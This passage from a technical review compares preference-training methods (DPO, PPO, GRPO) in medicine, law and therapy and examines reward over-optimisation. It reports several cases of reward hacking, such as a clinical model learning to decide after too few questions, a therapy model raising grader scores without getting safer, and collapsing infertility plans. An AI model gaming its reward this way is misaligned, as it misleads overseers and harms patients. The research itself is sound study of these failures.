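Their reinforcement learning method adds secondary rewards one at a time, such as a reward for citing real statutes. When the score on a development set stops improving, it drops the current reward and returns to the best version of the model so far. This raised the SFT model's score by only 0.012, a tenth of the gain from SFT, and plain GRPO raised it by almost nothing.

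### Which professional tasks have checkable answers

Exam questions are the easiest to check, but some professional tasks can be checked too. A program can recalculate a drug dose or a financial ratio, and look up whether a cited statute exists. Hu and colleagues compared the model's predicted charges, fines and prison terms with those in court records. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes rewards for models that translate legislation into formal rules. The rewards use tests taken from legal commentaries and worked examples, so the translated rules have to give the same result as an expert's example.

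A recorded decision is weaker evidence of the right answer than an answer key. In a criminal case, another judge might reasonably have passed a different sentence, which a reward for matching the record would count as a mistake. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) notes that the oncologist's recorded choice is not necessarily the only defensible one. Its reward therefore comes from an AI judge that sees the oncologist's plan and reasoning, and gives the model separate scores from 0 to 5 for gathering information, choosing a treatment and justifying the choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI judges as a common fallback when researchers cannot easily verify an answer.

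Explanations for patients, legal advice and discharge summaries have no single correct version, but parts of them can be checked. For example, a program can compare the doses in a discharge summary with the patient's chart, but it cannot determine whether the summary starts with what the next doctor needs to know.

### Right answers from poor reasoning

Even a perfect answer key checks only the final answer. A policy that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and eight guesses include at least one correct answer 90% of the time. GRPO then reinforces the faulty reasoning before a lucky guess as strongly as it would reinforce sound reasoning. Over many questions, sound reasoning should be reinforced more often because it is right more often. But the policy can still learn a shortcut that works on most training questions and fails on unusual patients.

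Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested a checkable reward in simulated consultations, where they could calculate the best possible procedure exactly. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, could ask about findings one at a time before choosing an action. The reward was the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question. Training with GRPO on this reward often raised the average score but also taught the model to decide too early. In one case of severe abdominal pain, the best procedure was to check four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the trained model chose an action after checking one.

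Such shortcuts can raise the average reward because high-risk cases are rare. Only 2 of the 60 test cases for diagnosis were high-risk. Suppose a policy asks one fewer question in every case, which saves 0.03 per case but loses 0.8 in value on each high-risk case. The average loss is 0.8 × 2/60 = 0.027, so the average reward rises even though the policy does much worse on the high-risk cases.

Murphy and Saenz reduced the problem by also rewarding useful questions. After each answer, they calculated how much it had reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, measured as entropy, and added a multiple of that reduction to the training reward. Across three training runs, the diagnostic model did better on average than with the original reward, and no run collapsed on high-risk patients. The test set included only two such patients, so this is weak evidence of safety. The right multiple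 also varied between tasks, and the model asked needless questions when the bonus was too large.

The bonus was possible only because the simulator had the exact probability of every condition and finding. A hospital does not have these probabilities for real patients, so it would need clinicians or an AI grader to judge whether the model had asked the right questions.

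## Does it matter whether the model learns from its own new answers?

PPO and GRPO train online, on answers the model has just written, while standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. Online training needs thousands of new answers scored within hours, so in practice projects use a reward model, an AI grader or an answer key instead of paying experts to score each answer.

The argument for online training is that the model makes new mistakes as it learns, and a fixed dataset has no comparisons that would correct them.

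### An answer that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with only three possible answers to illustrate the problem. The reference model is equally likely to write the first or second answer and never writes the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
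|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that PPO learns | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second answers, the DPO loss on this pair is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is lowest when b is zero, whatever the value of a, as long as a is above zero. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO cannot learn such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes.

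Real language models give every answer some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. Suppose the reference model writes the third answer once in a thousand times and β is 0.1. If the reward model scored the third answer 0.84 higher than the first, the best policy for PPO would write it nine times as often as the first. A reward model that wasn't trained on similar answers could make that error. But PPO at least scores the third answer and applies the KL penalty when the model writes it, whereas the DPO loss never includes that answer. In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncompared answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

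They then ran experiments on Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are now old models. One of the methods they tried was iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (SafeRLHF) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
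| Helpfulness score (SafeRLHF) | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming (APPS) | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO was about as safe as iterative DPO and much more helpful. In competitive programming, a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, rather than on its own attempts, wrote meaningless code. Iterative DPO also did worse than SFT, even though the labels from test cases were almost perfect.

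A mismatch between the starting model and the preference pairs explains some of DPO's trouble. When Xu and colleagues started from a model trained on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe brought it to 80.8%. The gain from SFT is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' advice to run SFT on the preferred answers first.

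PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, PPO cut the introductory programming score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages restored the score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. The result of a comparison between DPO and PPO can therefore depend heavily on how well a team tunes PPO.

### How new the answers have to be

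A later experiment shows that DPO itself works well on new answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write answers and trained another copy on them. After every s updates, they replaced the writing copy with the latest version of the trained one. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the writing copy is never replaced. They call anything in between semi-online.

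For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For ordinary user requests, an existing reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores given by GPT-4o on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test general requests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
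| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and about half in mathematics. The DPO loss did not cause this shortfall, since online DPO did about as well as GRPO. In mathematics, answers from a copy of the model up to 100 updates old worked as well as brand-new ones. For general requests, letting the copy get that old made training unstable. That run had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes through all of them.

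Semi-online training lets many machines generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update, because the copy of the model that writes them stays the same between replacements. But online and semi-online DPO lose much of what made DPO attractive to a small team, because they need a judge during training and hardware to generate answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used at least 40 H200 GPUs.

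### New answers, a reward model or more judging

In iterative DPO, the policy learns from its own new answers, a separate reward model labels them, and that model usually labels many more answers than the original dataset contains. Any of these three differences could explain why iterative DPO does better than offline DPO.

The benefit of a reward model is puzzling, because a reward model trained on the same pairs has no information beyond what the pairs contain. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied this with general dialogue and small Pythia models in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled the data with a larger reward model and treated its scores as the true preferences. They then trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT model on the same pairs.

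The ordinary reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of several new answers. One likely reason is that the implicit reward can fit almost any labels. It sums changes in the probabilities of many tokens, while the reward model adds only a single small output layer. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise them, but the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance.

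They then gave DPO the benefit of a reward model without any new answers. Their method, DP3O, uses the reward model to estimate the probability p that the preferred answer in each existing pair really is better. Ordinary DPO treats this probability as 1. DP3O replaces it with

α + (1 − α) · p,

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. As with the soft labels that Bai and colleagues used, the loss on that pair then has a minimum, here at a gap of 1.73 between the implicit rewards.

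| Method | Wins against the SFT model | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO. In this experiment, DP3O closed 71% of the gap against the SFT model but only 40% of the gap against the dataset's preferred answers. A separate reward model therefore accounts for a substantial part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

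Judging more answers could account for some of the rest. Iterative DPO generated eight answers to each of about 4,700 prompts, or 37,600 answers, compared with 9,400 in the original pairs. The best and worst of eight answers usually differ more than two chosen at random, which gives the model a clearer training signal. The researchers could have measured this effect by generating all eight answers to each prompt with the SFT model and running DPO once on the best and worst.

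The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues is better evidence that new answers help, because offline and online DPO used the same reward model or answer checker. They also seem to have used a similar amount of judging, since the pipeline generates answers for each update, however old the copy of the model that writes them is. In some runs, though, they updated the reference model along with that copy, which let the policy move further from its starting point and may have contributed to the result.

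Training on the model's own new answers seems to help, but only if the judge is good enough. Zhang and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random before training. The table gives the average of the two win rates.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of labels flipped, the reward model had learned little, and each round of iterative DPO trained the policy on the reward model's mistakes. The final policy was much worse than the SFT model. A team with a small set of unreliable expert labels may therefore do better to train only on the original pairs.

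### A matched test in psychotherapy

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) provide the closest matched test in an expert field. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which patients examine their thoughts and try out changes in behaviour. The model played the therapist, another model played a patient with one of about 13,000 written profiles, and each spoke five times.

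An AI grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rated the conversation on skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. The reward combined the scores for nine skills, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and subtracted 0.1 for each of four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. It left out the other two of the scale's 11 skills because clinicians agreed too little on them for training.

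For GRPO, the policy had four conversations with each of 16 patients before every update, or 17,920 conversations over 280 updates. For DPO, the starting model had four conversations with each of about 4,500 patients, roughly 18,000 in all. The best and worst of the four formed a preference pair if their rewards differed by at least 0.05. Both methods used the same starting model, grader and reward, and almost the same amount of judging.

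Huang and colleagues also tested SFT on transcripts of human therapists, and an algorithm that improved the instructions in the prompt without changing the model.

| Skill | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Better prompt | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.142 | 0.417 |
| Asking for feedback | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.375 | 0.650 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.606 | 0.322 | 0.775 | 0.808 | 0.783 |
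| Pacing | 0.189 | 0.139 | 0.625 | 0.508 | 0.600 |
| Setting homework | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.342 | 0.167 |
| Average of nine skills | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.342 | 0.493 | 0.593 |

DPO achieved less than a third of GRPO's gain. The scores for individual skills suggest that DPO was limited by what the starting model could already do. The starting model almost never set an agenda, so hardly any of the DPO pairs could teach it to. With GRPO, a rare attempt could earn a higher reward and become more common, which gave later updates more attempts to build on. On interpersonal effectiveness, where the starting model was already fairly good, DPO did almost as well as GRPO. Pacing does not fit this explanation, because the starting model was poor at it, yet DPO improved it slightly more than GRPO did.

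The comparison was not perfectly matched. GRPO learned from all four conversations with each patient, while DPO used at most two. The algorithms also differed, and without an online DPO run, the test can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of new conversations. Since Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference between online DPO and GRPO, the new conversations are a more likely cause of the gap than the algorithm.

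The optimised prompt achieved 73% of GRPO's gain. The original prompt only described the model as a professional therapist and instructed it to be colloquial and concise, so it is unsurprising that the model rarely set an agenda or homework. A team should probably improve its prompt before paying for training. The study did not combine the optimised prompt with GRPO, so it is unclear how much training would add to a good prompt.

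### Clinicians' ratings, safety and cost

The AI grader that supplied the reward also scored the comparison, which could favour the method trained most directly on its scores. Clinicians also found that GRPO improved on the untrained model. Two practitioners trained in the therapy, both co-authors of the paper, rated 20 conversations from each model without knowing which was which. The average skill score was 0.15 for the untrained model and 0.57 for the GRPO model. An outside clinician who rated ten conversations from each gave averages of 0.19 and 0.69.

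None of the clinicians rated the DPO model, so the evidence that GRPO beats DPO comes entirely from the AI grader. The grader's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with clinicians' ratings across the skills. This is about as high as the 0.58 between two clinicians, but low enough that training could exploit weaknesses in the grader.

The GRPO model's gain over the untrained model does not seem to depend on one grader or one patient simulator. Two other AI graders also preferred the GRPO model, and it kept its advantage with two patient simulators not used in training. It also improved on the two skills left out of the reward. These checks did not include the DPO model.

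The safety penalty turned out to be necessary. Huang and colleagues ran GRPO again without it and had the AI grader assess the result.

| Model | Average skill score | Average rate of unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Without the penalty, the model became far more skilled at therapy by the grader's standards but no safer. Larger penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often destabilised training. The clinicians found that even with the chosen penalty, the model failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations, which is down from 50% before training but still far too often for unsupervised use.

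The main run cost about $700 at public prices, and $576 of that was for the AI grader. DPO would save little here, because it needs almost as many graded conversations. The comparison would change if clinicians did the grading, because even at five minutes each, 18,000 conversations would take them 1,500 hours, while the whole GRPO run took less than four and a half hours.

All the training and testing used short conversations with simulated patients. A higher score means the model does more of what the rating scale rewards, and nobody has tested whether real patients get better.

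### Results in statistics, cardiology and law

Other comparisons in specialist fields are less controlled. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) adapted a 3-billion-parameter model to statistics. They reported that DPO gave better and more consistent quality than GRPO, and they included DPO in their recommended procedure.

This result shows that GRPO does not always win, but the two methods used different data. DPO used 2,382 preference pairs in statistics and 2,393 in mathematics, while the GRPO dataset had 2,255 pairs in statistics. The preferred answers in the GRPO dataset had also appeared in SFT, so the model may have had less left to learn from them. The result supports DPO as a workable choice for a small team, but it cannot show that learning from fixed pairs is better.

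*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records and justify each diagnosis. A separate model gave the reasoning a grounding score by estimating whether the patient's record and any retrieved medical text supported or contradicted it. The GRPO reward combined this score with the correctness of the diagnosis and the format of the answer.

The DPO pairs came from several different models. The answer with the best grounding was preferred and the one with the worst was rejected, whether or not the diagnoses were right. Each table cell gives diagnostic accuracy (F1 for the top three diagnoses) followed by average grounding.

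| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 / 45.3 | 49.1 / 34.8 | 38.7 / 62.4 | 54.5 / 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 / 19.4 | 47.2 / 24.9 | 39.7 / 51.4 | 53.9 / 58.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 / 34.3 | 39.9 / 2.1 | 46.3 / 68.9 | 46.8 / 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 / 21.5 | 33.8 / 0.3 | 47.9 / 37.6 | 49.3 / 38.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 / 37.1 | 36.6 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 62.5 | 54.9 / 46.2 |

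GRPO had the highest accuracy with every model, but only GRPO received a reward for correct diagnoses, so this is weak evidence that online training helps. Grounding is a fairer comparison because both methods trained for it. GRPO did better with the two Llama models, DPO did better with two of the three Gemma models, and the two methods were almost level with the third. Training on fixed answers from other models can evidently work very well for a specific quality such as grounding. In some cases the models that wrote those answers may have been stronger than the one being trained, which would have given DPO an advantage.

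In law, Tamo and colleagues tested GRPO on 173 bar exam questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers whose reasoning was supported by the legal sources rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. This suggests that online training can make a model less likely to reach right answers through poor reasoning. The study did not test DPO, so it doesn't show whether offline training would have done the same.

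None of these specialist studies compares RLHF, RLAIF and DPO under the same conditions. *TherapyGym* and *EvidenceRL* used automatic judges, and *StatLLaMA* relied heavily on preferences generated by Gemini. A fair comparison would separately vary where the labels come from and whether the model learns from its own new answers, while keeping the number of judged answers the same in every run. Experts would then compare the finished models blind.

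### Bringing experts into online training

Experts cannot judge every new answer, but they can judge a sample in each round of training. A team can train on an initial set of expert-labelled pairs, have the trained policy answer a few hundred new prompts, and ask experts to compare those answers. The team can then use the new comparisons for another round of DPO or to update a reward model. If the reward model's rankings often differ from the experts', the team should pay for more expert comparisons before relying on the model alone to label thousands of answers.

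## Which methods over-optimise, and how soon

Experts need to keep checking a model during training because further training can make it worse. RLHF, RLAIF and DPO all raise a proxy reward, and all can over-optimise. They differ in how good the model gets before it starts to decline and how much worse it then gets.

### Why a higher score first helps and then harms

Early in training, the policy's answers closely resemble those the experts compared, so the reward model scores them fairly accurately and a higher score usually means a better answer. But training reinforces all high-scoring answers, including those the reward model has overrated.

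Random errors in the score would make the model improve less than its score suggests, but would not make it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any rise in the score is a real rise in quality.

A decline in answer quality requires another kind of error. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those the experts compared, and patterns the reward model learned may no longer hold. For example, longer answers may have been better in most comparisons because the shorter ones left out something important. The reward model can then keep rewarding length even once the extra text is padding.

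### The founding experiment

To plot true quality throughout training, Gao and colleagues would have needed a huge number of human judgments. They used a simulation instead, in which a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges:

1. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
2. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.
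3. They optimised a policy against each proxy, and the gold model scored the policy's answers.

The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training: the policy generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

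If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R closely follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α represents the benefit of optimisation and β the harm from over-optimisation. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both values depended on reward model size for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning a single α fitted reward models of every size and only β varied.

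For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many answers each distance requires. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

With these values, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β = 2 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4. Reaching d = 4 would mean choosing from 24 million answers, so nobody would lose the whole gain by accident. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

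PPO can reach the harmful range much more easily. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero when d is about 2.7 (e) times its value at the peak. If a run is at its best after 1,000 updates, the formula implies that it will lose its entire gain by about 2,700.

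Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on four times as many comparisons also helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Reward models built on current language models may need fewer, but many expert datasets have only about 2,000. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

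The simulation covers only a proxy's errors in predicting its labels. In a real project, the experts' labels may also miss something important, such as whether a treatment works. True quality could then peak earlier than the experts' judgments suggest.

### DPO over-optimises too

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, a similar method whose loss drops to zero once the gap between the two answers reaches a set margin. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each combination of method and model size, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

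With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When the constraint was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data, or about 23,000 pairs. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model started to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

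IPO can over-optimise too. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, models trained with either DPO or IPO could get worse after about 1,000 updates, roughly half a pass through the 62,600 training pairs.

This happens because the DPO loss, as described earlier, barely constrains the probability of uncompared answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that contradictory labels create the same problem. If the reference model is equally likely to write answers A and B, and two clinicians disagree about which is better, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy also makes them equally likely, whether at 50% each or 1% each.

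The usual training statistics, the DPO loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly, were not useful guides to the quality of its answers, so they cannot be used to detect over-optimisation. Penalising length did not prevent over-optimisation, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

### A comparison with the same judge

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested DPO and online reinforcement learning on the same task, again with a gold reward model in place of people. For reinforcement learning, they used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones.

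| Training | Best result during training | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 15.7% |
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% |

Online training reached a slightly higher peak but then lost almost nine-tenths of its gain, while DPO lost only about 3 points. Reinforcement learning can keep finding new answers that the reward model overrates, so an unmonitored run is riskier.

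Larger models did not necessarily collapse. Dr. GRPO raised a 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 46.4% to 87.3%. The task and the data also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 27.3% to 66.9% on summaries but fell from 37.8% to 26.9% on general instructions, which had less than a tenth as many training prompts. A team therefore cannot copy a safe number of updates from another project.

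### A collapse in infertility care

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*. Researchers at a hospital in Chengdu used 8,201 patient records to train OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, to plan infertility treatment. For each patient, the model had to output its reasoning, the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 treatment strategies, one of 12 drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose.

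The researchers first ran SFT on the recorded decisions, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then built a smaller set of 1,678 samples for DPO and GRPO, made up of 50 rare cases, 628 from categories the SFT model often confused, and 1,000 general ones. They tested every model on 821 other patients.

DPO slightly improved the choice of treatment strategy after one pass through the data. The team then trained the model for longer to check whether one pass was enough.

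| Measure | SFT | DPO, one pass | DPO, two passes | DPO, up to ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment strategy | 73.8% | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Type of infertility | 92.6% | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Average error in starting dose | 43.9 IU | 45.1 IU | 55.5 IU | 58.5 IU |

After one pass, the share of answers with at least one correct initial diagnosis had already fallen to 41.3%, from 87.5% after SFT. The diagnosis is free text, while the other measures in the table are categories or numbers, so a team that checked only the categories and numbers would have missed the drop.

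GRPO did not collapse like this, though its best result also came after the first of five passes. Its reward came from a program that compared the infertility type, strategy, regimen and dose with the patient's record, so strange text could not earn a high score. A reward model, like the one in Ono and colleagues' experiment, is more likely to score such text highly.

### Over-optimisation or overfitting?

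With only 1,678 samples, the DPO model may have overfitted, memorising its training cases so that it does well on them but badly on new ones. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of over-optimisation, because the score on a limited set of examples is itself a proxy. The distinction still matters in practice, because more cases should help a model that overfits, while over-optimisation can occur even with plentiful data.

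A small number of prompts can make DPO unstable. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO on 97 pairs improved slightly on SFT, but DPO on 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts never did.

The infertility results point to over-optimisation rather than ordinary overfitting. The team planned to stop the longest run when its loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. That run still produced worse treatment plans than the two-pass run, so its held-out loss was probably still falling while the plans deteriorated. In ordinary overfitting, the held-out loss would have risen.

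Second, 59% of the test patients had received standard IVF (in vitro fertilisation), so a model that recommended it to everyone would have been 59% accurate. A model that had memorised its training cases would probably still recommend it often. An accuracy of 12% means the model was avoiding the most common correct answer or no longer giving a usable one. Likelihood displacement could have contributed, since many of the SFT model's answers had only one wrong field and probably resembled the correct ones.

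Over-optimisation therefore seems the more likely explanation, though the small dataset may have brought it on sooner. The fall was also unusually steep for a second pass that added only about 190 updates, so a fault in the training setup is possible. The researchers could test the collapsed model on its own training cases. Correct plans would mean it had overfitted, while failures would mean the DPO loss had pushed it away from good answers altogether.

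### Higher scores, but fewer specialists' votes

GRPO had the best automatic scores overall, but specialists preferred the SFT model. Two reproductive medicine specialists reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They rated both models' answers from 1 to 5, then chose the best from the SFT answer, the GRPO answer and the plan in the patient's record.

| Measure | SFT | GRPO |
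|---|---|---|
| Treatment strategy | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| At least one correct initial diagnosis | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Specialists' rating of the reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Specialists' rating of the plan's feasibility | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Answers with unsupported statements | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The recorded plan won the remaining 22.6%. GPT-4o had drafted the reasoning that accompanied the recorded plans, and the models' answers were more complete, so this result does not mean that the model plans treatment better than doctors do.

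GRPO's gain in accuracy over SFT was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The GRPO model chose the right strategy for about 22 more patients than the SFT model did. Among patients who had standard IVF, it was right in about 25 more cases, but among the 96 who had standard ICSI, in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, it was right in about nine fewer. Rewarding a model for matching the record encourages it to give the most common recommendation, and the GRPO model seems to have learned to do so more often.

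The reward also ignored the written reasoning, so training could make it worse without penalty. The specialists' choices fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak. Both specialists were co-authors of the study. One preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%. They gave the same rating 41% of the time, and the small differences in average ratings were not statistically significant after correction.

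It is also unclear how well the specialists' ratings measure good treatment. The specialists rated the feasibility of the SFT model's plans at 4.23 on average when the dose matched the record and 4.19 when it did not. They evidently judged the plan as a whole, and a fluent explanation may have influenced them. Neither their ratings nor the match with the record shows whether a patient would have had a successful pregnancy.

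The specialists reviewed GRPO answers from only one point in training, so the study cannot show that their opinion of GRPO rose and then fell. They reviewed no DPO answers, so the evidence against DPO comes entirely from automatic scores.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it does not correct the reward. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Ono and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, including zero, and the collapse to 21.0% occurred with the best of the six.

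A stronger constraint in DPO has a similar drawback. *Antislop* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model to avoid overused phrases. With DPO, its writing deteriorated substantially once it ranked more than 40% of the training pairs correctly. Strengthening the constraint by raising β to 1.0 reduced the damage but made the model 15.9% less effective at avoiding the phrases. A KL penalty is worth having because it slows the decline and gives a team more time to notice it.

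Early stopping can preserve most of the gain if the team knows when to stop. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, stopping at the peak would have left Dr. GRPO at 55.8% instead of 21.0%. But the infertility team's longest DPO run shows that loss on held-out pairs can be a misleading guide to when to stop, so experts need to compare answers the model generates at several points during training.

Many projects can check for over-optimisation by running blind comparisons against the SFT model. With 200 comparisons per version, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to separate two similar versions but small enough to detect a collapse. Checking five versions would take 1,000 comparisons, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. The team should then test the chosen version on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results is usually somewhat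 inflated.

Cheap automatic measurements can help developers decide when to pay for expert review. Shi and colleagues recommend watching the model's ten most likely next tokens. Over-optimisation is likely when their combined probability falls, or when probability starts to concentrate on fewer of them after having spread more evenly.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) recommends choosing which DPO version to keep by checking whether the preferred answers are still more probable than under the reference model. This was the best guide in its tests of 16 DPO settings on customer service tasks, where one setting reduced the banking score to 0.01. It is not a strict rule, since Rafailov and colleagues found that quality can improve at first while the preferred answers become less probable. A large fall in their probability is still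 a good reason to ask experts to look at the model's answers.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models, usually trained on the same preference pairs from different random starting points. Suppose three models give one answer rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another answer rewards of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The second answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but only because one model gave it 3.0, which may be too high. A cautious ensemble uses the lowest reward, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average, and so ranks the first answer higher.

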